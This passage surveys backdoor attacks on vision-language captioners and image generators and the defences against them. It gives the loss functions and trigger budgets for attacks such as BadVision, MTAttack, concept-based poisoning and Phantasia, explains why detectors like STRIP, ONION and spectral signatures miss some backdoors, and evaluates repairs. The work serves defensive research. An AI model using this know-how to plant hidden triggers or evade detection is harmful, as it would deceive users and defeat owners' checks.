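In *BadVision*, Liu and Zhang alter the image encoder of a vision-language model so that it encodes every triggered image like one chosen picture, such as the Mona Lisa. They leave the language model unchanged, but it describes the chosen picture because it receives nearly the same features that picture would produce. This target is the captioning counterpart of the fixed picture in *BAAAN*.

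Write $f_0$ for the original encoder, $f$ for the altered one, $\Delta$ for the trigger and $x_{\text{tar}}$ for the attacker's picture. The two main losses, averaged over the training images $x$, are

$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\cos\big(f(x+\Delta),\, f_0(x_{\text{tar}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_u = -\cos\big(f(x),\, f_0(x)\big)$$

The first loss moves the features of triggered images towards those of the attacker's picture, and the second keeps the features of clean images unchanged. A third loss trains the encoder to ignore other noise patterns, so that a detector is less likely to find the trigger.

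The trigger is faint noise that changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Before altering the encoder, Liu and Zhang adjust the noise until it moves the original encoder's features towards the target. The encoder then needs smaller changes, which should make the attack harder to detect. Training requires only 5,000 images, without captions.

The attack was tested on the encoders of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 with images from five datasets. A caption counted as a success if it contained the target's main concept, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The attack's success rate was 100% on every dataset for LLaVA and 98% or 99% for MiniGPT-4.

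In LLaVA, the noise alone might explain part of this. When Liu and Zhang applied an adversarial attack with the same noise limit to the unaltered encoder, LLaVA described the target for 10% to 53% of images, depending on the dataset. For MiniGPT-4, the rate was at most 3%.

The average similarity between triggered images and the target was about 0.85 for LLaVA's encoder, compared with 0.29 for clean images in the original encoder. The match is not exact, so traces of the original picture may remain, but they seem to be of little use to the language model. LLaVA answered yes-or-no questions about the original pictures with 54% accuracy on triggered images, which is close to guessing.

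Changing the features has two advantages for the attacker over training the model to write a fixed caption. The model can answer follow-up questions consistently, because all its answers depend on the same altered features. The backdoor also carries over to other models that use the encoder. Liu and Zhang put the encoder they had altered for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA into the 13-billion-parameter version. In a test on 2,000 COCO photographs, the larger model described the target for every triggered image and for no clean ones, without further training.

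*BackdoorVLM* reached a success rate of only 52.7% with this method. It apparently used the noise patch instead of a trigger adjusted to the encoder, which would make the task harder. It also asked varied questions and counted an answer only if it named the target's main concept. A model that receives the features of the Mona Lisa could answer a question about colour correctly for the painting without naming it, and that answer would not count.

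### Several triggers with different targets

In MTAttack, Wang and colleagues give each trigger its own target caption, so the attacker can choose between several outputs when using the backdoor. For example, one trigger produces a description of Elon Musk in a Tesla factory, and another produces a description of Taylor Swift near an outdoor stage. The attacker needs access to the image encoder, which is often public, but doesn't control the fine-tuning.

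The main difficulty is that the encoder may give images with different triggers similar features, which leads the model to confuse the targets. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust all the triggers together before poisoning the data. Each trigger is noise over the whole image, with changes of up to 24 levels out of 255. Let $p_0$ be a reference point for clean images in the encoder's feature space, and let $p_1$ to $p_N$ be the reference points for the $N$ triggers. If $g$ is the encoder, $\delta_i$ a trigger and $s(i,k)$ the cosine similarity between $g(x+\delta_i)$ and $p_k$, the loss is

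$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(i,i)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{N}e^{s(i,k)}} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g(x+\delta_i)-p_i\rVert_2^2$$

The first term moves images with the same trigger towards their own reference point and away from the others. The second gathers them more tightly around that point. The attack adjusts the triggers and reference points together.

The loss does not involve the target captions. The model learns from the fine-tuning data which caption belongs to which trigger, so an image with the first trigger does not have to resemble Elon Musk in the encoder's features. The attacker can therefore reuse the triggers for other captions. Wang and colleagues used the same four triggers to train Qwen2.5-VL to write about people, road signs, harmful acts or web links, with success rates between 94.6% and 96.8%.

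The next table gives results for four triggers on COCO photographs. The second figure in each cell is the share of outputs that contain another trigger's target.

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Blended pictures | 93.7%, 6.1% | 38.4%, 45.4% |
| VL-Trojan | 92.4%, 7.4% | 0.05%, 70.1% |
| MTAttack | 99.4%, 0.6% | 98.5%, 0.9% |

In LLaVA, MTAttack improved only modestly on the older attacks, which already kept the targets mostly separate. In Qwen, the older attacks mostly confused the targets, while MTAttack produced the right ones reliably. With eight triggers, LLaVA still produced the right target for 97.9% of COCO images.

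The attack needs a lot of poisoned data, with 800 images per trigger, or 3,200 for four triggers. Wang and colleagues used 400 images in the single-trigger experiments, so their results do not isolate the effect of adding targets. For example, on Flickr30k, the success rate of the blended-picture trigger in Qwen rose from 27.0% with one target to 46.7% with two, perhaps because each trigger had twice as many examples.

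### Objects in the picture as triggers

Shen and colleagues designed two attacks that respond to what a photograph shows, so nobody has to alter the image. In the first, a small classifier scores how strongly each training image shows a concept such as a dog. They chose a threshold that about 1% of the images exceed and inserted the attacker's phrase into those images' captions. The autoencoder that weakened the pixel triggers did not stop this attack, because the dog is still visible in the rebuilt photograph.

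This is a training-level attack, and in LLaVA it depended on giving the poisoned examples extra weight. On Flickr8k, the success rate was 0% at normal weight, 33% at 10 times that weight, 67% at 100 times and 100% at 1,000 times. These rates are all multiples of one third, so the test may have included as few as three triggered photographs.

On COCO, the attack succeeded every time, but it lowered LLaVA's CIDEr on clean images by 19.8 points, compared with 3.0 for a plain patch. The attacker also cannot keep the trigger out of a buyer's tests. If 1% of the buyer's photographs exceed the threshold and the backdoor always works, a buyer who captions 300 photographs has about a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once.

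In the second attack, Shen and colleagues train a model to stop describing cats as cats. They add a branch that predicts words from the strength of 100 named visual features, such as "pointed ears" and "long tail". They find the 20 features that contribute most to the word "cat" and train the model to suppress them, while keeping its ordinary output close to that of the branch. They then remove the branch. The resulting model often describes a cat as a dog, although they did not specify a replacement.

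The attack counted as a success when the backdoored model's caption left out the word "cat" and a clean model's caption included it. The total success rate was 98.9% with COCO as the training data and 34.1% with the smaller Flickr8k dataset. A language model sorted the 174 COCO successes into 126 captions that named something else, 26 that used a synonym such as "kitten" and 22 that left the animal out. The published rates fit a test set of 176 photographs, so the COCO-trained model replaced the cat with something else in about 72% of cases.

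Shen and colleagues removed cats from the data for the stage that plants the backdoor, but not from the earlier stage that trains the branch. Their emphasis on the absence of cats from the attack's training data therefore applies only to the later stage. The attack also fits the usual definition of a backdoor poorly, because it has no trigger separate from the subject and the attacker does not choose the replacement. It resembles poisoning that changes how a model treats one subject, though it can affect others too. After the attack on "cat", the rate at which the model left out "mouse" rose from 20% to 80%.

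### Newer and larger models

Newer models can also learn image triggers. Zhang and colleagues tested three triggers on Qwen3-VL in four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters: a patch, a blended picture, and an invisible pattern that varied with the image. Each trigger made all four models give the attacker's answer for 100% of triggered images.

But their default poisoning rate was 50%, so these results do not show how little poisoned data is enough. At 1% poisoning in *BackdoorVLM*, the blended picture worked less well in Qwen2.5-VL than in the older LLaVA-1.5. It is unknown whether Qwen3-VL is even harder to backdoor at that rate. Zhang and colleagues did not test Qwen3-VL with text triggers, substituted concepts or a different image as the target.

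*BackdoorVLM*, MTAttack, BadVision, the concept-guided attacks and Zhang and colleagues' experiments all use open models with at most 32 billion parameters. None includes larger open models or closed models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series.

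## Detecting a backdoor from the model's outputs

A fixed target leaves two signs in a model's outputs. When every triggered photograph produces the same text, changing the rest of the photograph hardly changes the caption. When the attacker's text is inserted into an ordinary caption, some of its words are very improbable in context. STRIP, an older defence designed for image classifiers, checks for the first sign, and ONION, an older defence designed for text models, checks for the second. Tran and Nguyen adapted both to vision-language models.

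### Mixing the image with other images

STRIP blends a suspect image with several clean ones and classifies each blend. Without a trigger, a stop sign blended with a beach, a kitchen and a crowd should produce varied and uncertain predictions. If the classifier confidently predicts the same class every time, the image may contain a trigger that survives the blending. STRIP measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities, so it does not directly apply to a captioner, which has no fixed list of classes.

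Tran and Nguyen therefore use perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. For a sentence $s$ of $N$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})\right)$$

STRIP-P blends an image in equal parts with each of five others and calculates the perplexity of the five resulting captions. If every word in a caption has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

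For the next step, their text uses the variance of the five perplexities, but their published algorithm uses the mean. The choice can matter. Suppose a backdoored model writes the same sentence for all five blends, with a perplexity of 40 each time, while the captions from a clean image have perplexities of 20, 35, 50, 30 and 65. Both means are 40, but the variances are 0 and 250.

In the published charts, STRIP-P separates nearly all triggered images from clean ones for two attacks, AnyDoor and Shadowcast, but no false-alarm rate is reported. The test also needs a triggered image. Blending weakens the trigger along with the rest of the picture, so a backdoor that responds only to the full-strength trigger could escape detection.

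### Removing improbable words

ONION scores each word by how much the perplexity falls when that word is left out:

$$F_i = \mathrm{PPL}(s) - \mathrm{PPL}(s \text{ without word } i)$$

For example, the caption "a brown dog banana runs across the grass" has a perplexity of about 56 if "banana" has a probability of 1 in 100,000, "runs" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it follows "banana", and each of the other six words has a probability of 1 in 10. Without "banana", the probability of "runs" rises to 1 in 10 and the perplexity falls to 10, so "banana" scores 46. If "brown" is removed instead and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 72 because the improbable words make up a larger share of the caption, so "brown" scores −16.

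This works less well for an inserted sentence, because removing one word, such as "successfully" from "i have successfully attacked this model, lol", leaves a remark that is just as out of place. Tran and Nguyen designed ONION-R for such cases. It repeatedly removes the word with the highest score and recalculates the scores, until the perplexity is at most 100 or all the scores have the same sign, a pattern they observed in ordinary sentences. It then deletes everything between the first and last of the removed words, to remove the rest of the attacker's text.

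This filter reduced the success rate of TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8%, and that of VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%. In the published examples, the attacks insert whole sentences, and a single word may be harder to detect. The caption with "banana" has a perplexity below 100, so ONION-R would leave it unchanged. The odd word would raise the perplexity of a longer caption even less. With fifteen ordinary words instead of seven, the perplexity would be only about 24.

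The fall in success may also overstate how clean the captions are. If success requires the exact target text, as it did in the original TrojVLM experiments, deleting one word of that text counts as a failure of the attack, even if the rest is still visible. The last step of ONION-R should prevent most such cases, but it can also delete part of the real description if the filter has removed a word on either side of it. Tran and Nguyen don't report how good the filtered captions were for these two attacks, or how often the filter altered captions from clean models. A correct caption containing a rare word, such as the name of an unusual instrument, could easily cause a false alarm.

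The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the backdoor remains, and the model will still produce the attacker's text for anyone who runs it without the filter. Lyu makes a related criticism of defences for text models, including ONION, saying that they often give little insight into how the model was compromised. Still, if the filter's log shows that it keeps removing the same phrase from captions of unrelated photographs, the owner has good reason to suspect a backdoor. This evidence appears only after somebody has supplied triggered images.

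### Why a single changed noun escapes

Fan and colleagues tested several defences against their attack, in which the trigger changes one noun, such as "dog" to "cat". To test STRIP, they took one clean and one triggered image from each of two datasets and blended each with 500 others. The entropies of the resulting captions had very similar distributions for clean and triggered images. Two images per dataset are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a plausible explanation for the similarity is that the backdoor fixes only one word of the caption, while the rest still vary with the blend.

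The second test, spectral signatures, looks for a group of inputs whose internal features have all moved in the same direction. The defender finds the direction in which the features vary most and checks whether the suspicious images lie at one end of it. Fan and colleagues tried this on 1,000 clean and 200 triggered images and found that the test did not separate the two groups.

A short calculation explains why the shift has to be large. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images moves by a distance $d$ in one direction, the variance in that direction grows by

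$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is one sixth. $d$ would have to be about 2.7 times the standard deviation of ordinary photographs in their most variable direction for the shift alone to produce as much variance as they have in that direction. If only 5% of the images were triggered, $d$ would have to be about 4.6 times that standard deviation. When the trigger makes the features of a dog photograph resemble those of a cat, they shift much less than this, because the data already include ordinary photographs of cats.

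Activation clustering divides the activations of a network's last hidden layer into two groups. In a classifier, the defender does this separately for each label, so the images labelled "speed limit" would split into real speed-limit signs and stop signs with the trigger. Fan and colleagues instead treated all clean photographs as one large class. They compared silhouette scores, which are higher when a cluster is compact and well separated. By the rule they used, poisoned data usually scores more than 0.1 higher than clean data, but their poisoned data scored lower, with 0.606 against 0.679 on Flickr8k and 0.899 against 0.901 on Flickr30k.

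A closer equivalent of the original method would examine only photographs whose captions mention a cat and try to separate the triggered dogs from the real cats. This might work better, though the trigger's resemblance to a cat would still make it difficult. The published test therefore shows that a simple transfer of the method fails, but not that the best available version would.

ONION, which filters words by their perplexity scores, had mixed results. On 100 clean and 100 poisoned captions from Flickr8k, changing "dog" to "cat" made little difference to the scores. On Flickr30k, where "toothbrush" replaced "person", many more of the changed words had high scores. ONION detects words that don't make sense in context, so it is likely to miss a plausible noun chosen by an attacker.

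Searching the training data may work better than examining the model's outputs. Fan and colleagues concede that a defender could look for what their attack adds to the data, which is pairs of nearly identical pictures whose captions differ by one noun. Removing these pairs would defeat the attack, although an attacker could make the pairs less alike.

### Outputs that vary with the image

Tran and Nguyen designed their attack, Phantasia, to avoid both regularities. The triggered model performs a different task from the one the user requested, and its answer depends on the picture. ONION-R removed no words from these answers. STRIP-P still detected the attack when the answers had the wrong form for the requested task, such as "A house" instead of a full caption, but failed when the form was right.

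These results show that the attack evades two particular statistical tests, but they don't establish that it would deceive a user. In the main captioning experiment, the attacker made the model write an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. A slogan can be fluent and suit the picture, but someone who asked for a description would probably notice it. A defender could also detect it by using a second model to check whether the output is a description.

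Zhang and colleagues, who designed the TokenSwap attack, tried this kind of check by giving GPT-4o-mini a caption without the image and asking whether it was a natural and coherent description of a real scene. This can catch an implausible caption, such as one that describes kangaroos petting a woman. But without the image or a trusted caption to compare against, it can't detect the error in a plausible caption that calls a dog a cat.

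Phantasia's success rate on Flickr8k captions was 20.42% or 100%, depending on the measure. The lower figure comes from comparing each output with an expected answer using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure similarity in meaning. The higher figure comes from using a model to check whether each output followed the attacker's task.

The 100% score supports the conclusion that the trigger reliably changes the task. The same judge gave 0% on clean images, so it found no false triggers. But all four comparison attacks also scored 100% and 0%. Tran and Nguyen had retrained them for the new task, so these versions of TrojVLM and VLOOD no longer inserted the fixed texts that ONION-R had removed. The perfect scores of all four attacks suggest that a model can learn to switch tasks without Phantasia's training method.

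Phantasia's similarity score was 20.42%, compared with 12.31% to 16.35% for the other attacks, which supports a modest advantage in matching the expected answers. This score does not mean that Phantasia fails four times out of five, because many different slogans suit the same photograph. When the attacker's task was to name the most prominent colours, which leaves fewer possible answers, Phantasia reached 55.18% on one set of questions and 73.07% on another, but led the next-best attack by less than one percentage point.

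It is also unclear what the 20.42% measures. The tests used 1,000 samples, so a percentage of successes would have only one decimal place, as the four rates from the ONION-R experiment do. An average similarity would explain the extra digit but not the score of exactly zero for every model on clean Flickr8k images. An average success rate over several runs could explain both the extra digit and the zeros.

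### Testing a model without the trigger

In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test a downloaded model for backdoors that change one noun, before any triggered image arrives. They argue that training on poisoned captions makes the target noun more likely in general, but that the visible content of clean images normally hides this bias.

Their method weakens the visible content. It adds heavy noise to a clean photograph and compares the scores that the model gives each possible next word with and without the noise. If $\ell(w \mid V)$ is the score of word $w$ for the clear photograph and $\ell(w \mid V')$ the score for the noisy one, the method chooses words by

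$$(1+\lambda)\,\ell(w \mid V') - \lambda\,\ell(w \mid V)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is twice the noisy score minus the clear score, so it gives more weight to words that the picture does not support. A backdoored model whose target was "dog" described a skier as a dog in a blue jacket and a tennis player as a dog holding a racket. The method collects the invented words from 100 photographs and raises an alarm if the most common one leads the second most common by more than 2.3 percentage points.

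Guo and colleagues compared it with five other tests on InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, each with about 8 billion parameters. Two of these tests examine the model's attention. BYE, by Rong and colleagues, checks whether attention concentrates on a small part of the image. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, point out that a trigger spread over the whole image need not cause such concentration. Their test instead examines how attention divides among the system's instructions, the image and the user's question.

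The table shows the total results for six attacks, with 24 backdoored models for each attack and model type. The 72 clean models include the original releases and versions fine-tuned on clean data.

| Test | Sign of a backdoor | Backdoored models flagged, of 432 | Clean models flagged, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Output stays the same when images are mixed | 267 (62%) | 13 (18%) |
| Neural Cleanse | A search finds an unusually effective trigger | 215 (50%) | 12 (17%) |
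| BYE | Attention concentrates on part of the image | 344 (80%) | 8 (11%) |
| TCAP | Attention divides abnormally among parts of the input | 264 (61%) | 11 (15%) |
| ToT | Answer ignores changes to the prompt | 338 (78%) | 10 (14%) |
| HalluProbe | One invented word dominates | 405 (94%) | 5 (7%) |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BYE and TCAP, because they were designed to find poisoned training examples and Guo and colleagues converted them into tests of whole models. STRIP and ToT had an advantage because they received triggered images, which a defender would not normally have.

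Detection rates differed widely between attacks. STRIP flagged 70 of 72 models with a plain patch trigger but only 16 of 72 with a trigger that changes the colours of the whole image. BYE flagged 68 and 24 respectively, which agrees with the argument in *TCAP*. STRIP's success with the plain patch complicates Fan and colleagues' explanation, because these backdoors also changed only one noun. The size of the change in the caption is evidently not the only factor that affects detection.

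HalluProbe has the lowest false-alarm rate of the six, but that rate would still be a problem where backdoors are rare. If 1% of downloaded models had a backdoor, only about 12% of the models HalluProbe flagged would be backdoored. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on five false alarms. If the 72 models were independent, the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%, but they all descend from three releases, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

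A clean model fine-tuned on many photographs of dogs might also mention dogs that are not in the image, so testing the method on such models would help show whether it detects backdoors or only frequent words. Changing the pair of nouns, for instance from "cat" to "horse", made little difference to the results. But the method needs a repeated target word and access to the model's internal scores. Phantasia has no such word, and Guo and colleagues did not test the method on it.

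### Repairing a captioner

An owner who still has the training data can try to remove the poisoned examples and train again. Rong and colleagues did this with a method called BYE. They poisoned 10% of 10,000 Flickr30k photographs with a black-square trigger and fine-tuned a model on all the data. They used the model's attention to identify suspicious examples, then fine-tuned again without them.

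| | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before → after | 82.8% → 1.4% | 76.6% → 12.4% |
| CIDEr on clean images before → after | 71.0 → 70.6 | 48.6 → 47.2 |
| Poisoned examples found | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Flagged examples that were really poisoned | 95.8% | 95.7% |

These percentages imply that the filter wrongly removed about 35 of the 9,000 clean examples, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. It missed about 200 poisoned examples in each case. The InternVL filter missed slightly fewer, yet the backdoor remained more effective there, so the number of poisoned examples left doesn't fully determine how well the backdoor works.

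Cleaning each image before captioning it reduced caption quality much more. ZIP, an existing method that does this, cut attack success on LLaVA to 6.6% but also lowered CIDEr from 71.0 to 36.9. On InternVL, attack success was still 34.0% with ZIP, and CIDEr fell from 48.6 to 29.6.

*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) applies the idea behind STRIP during training. It alters blocks of each training image without changing the image's meaning, and penalises the model if its output distribution stays abnormally constant. This should discourage backdoors that always produce the same output, but it would have less effect on a backdoor whose output already varies with the image.

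Without the training data, the owner has to alter the finished model. Fan and colleagues tried two existing methods on their noun-changing backdoors. I-BAU repeatedly searches for small image changes that disturb the model and trains the model to ignore them. CLP removes channels (groups of neurons) that react too strongly to small changes in their input. On Flickr8k, I-BAU reduced the success rate from 85.7% to 59.3% and lowered CIDEr by 7%, while CLP reduced the success rate to 65.7% and lowered CIDEr by 8%. On Flickr30k, 56.4% of attacks still succeeded after I-BAU and 68.9% after CLP. Some of these attacks may have succeeded because the trigger itself looks like the target object, not because of the backdoor.

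### Inspecting models that produce images

Rawat and colleagues examined defences for image generators whose trigger is a particular list of random numbers. They first inspect the model itself for possible signs of tampering, such as a separate path through the network, large blocks of zeros in the weights, extreme values or an unusually large network. A defender can also run the model on ordinary inputs and look for neurons that never become active. These checks should also work on autoencoders, which have similar layers.

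If an attacker attaches a separate network to handle triggered inputs, as Gu and colleagues imagined, the outputs for all other inputs are exactly those of a clean model. A defender who can only send inputs would almost never find the extra network, though it would be easy to see for one who can read the model's structure.

In an ordinary network, inputs close to the trigger also give abnormal outputs, and Rawat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, random sampling has a nonzero chance of finding one. That chance can be negligible. In their example, outputs are abnormal only when all 128 input numbers are positive, which has a probability of $2^{-128}$, so a million random samples would almost certainly find none.

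A directed search is far more effective. For a generator $G$ and a suspected target $x_{\text{target}}$, the defender looks for the input $z$ that minimises

$$\lVert G(z) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2$$

The smallest distance from the target that the search found was 263 for a clean generator of small colour photographs and 0.22 for one with Salem and colleagues' backdoor, so in the second case it had recovered the target almost exactly. The search failed on one of Rawat and colleagues' own attacks, where the distance was 362.5, probably because the gradients that guide the search had vanished. Inspecting the weights exposed that attack in the small generators. When Rawat and colleagues applied the attack to StyleGAN, a large generator of faces, the weights looked normal, and a search seemed to be the only way to find the backdoor.

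They also attacked the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which can generate new images from random codes. The search found the target for all three attacks, with distances below 0.4, compared with 961 for a clean decoder. This is the closest of their experiments to an ordinary autoencoder, but the trigger was in the code rather than in a photograph.

For a full autoencoder $f$, the search needs a different goal. Even a clean one returns the attacker's picture if that picture is the input, because copying its input is its job. The defender could instead start from an ordinary photograph $x$ and look for a small change $\delta$ that maximises

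$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - (x+\delta) \rVert_2^2$$

Searching for a trigger would not require knowledge of the target. The search can also find weaknesses in clean networks, so the result would need to be compared with that from a clean autoencoder of the same design. A change to the input that turns many different photographs into the same picture would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor.

A backdoor is easier to detect in an autoencoder than in a captioner once a triggered photograph arrives, because the autoencoder's reconstruction error is large whether the backdoor outputs a fixed picture or inverts the image. Mixing images, as STRIP does, would detect only the fixed picture. A threshold set to flag the 1% of clean images with the highest reconstruction error would also falsely flag about 1% of similar photographs.

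Rawat and colleagues tested two repairs on generators of handwritten digits. Disabling half of the activations in one layer, starting with the weakest, disrupted the target output in their own three attacks but not in the attack by Salem and colleagues. After this pruning, only one of the models produced a digit in response to the trigger. Training a new network to copy the backdoored one on ordinary inputs removed the target in all four cases. The squared distance between the triggered output and the target rose from less than 1 to between 980 and 2,314, but the copies also changed the ordinary pictures somewhat.

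Training a new network to copy the old model's outputs works because the new network never sees the trigger during training. The same approach should work for autoencoders, but the owner may not need the old model's outputs, because an autoencoder learns from unlabelled pictures. Anyone with enough clean photographs and computing power can train a replacement directly.
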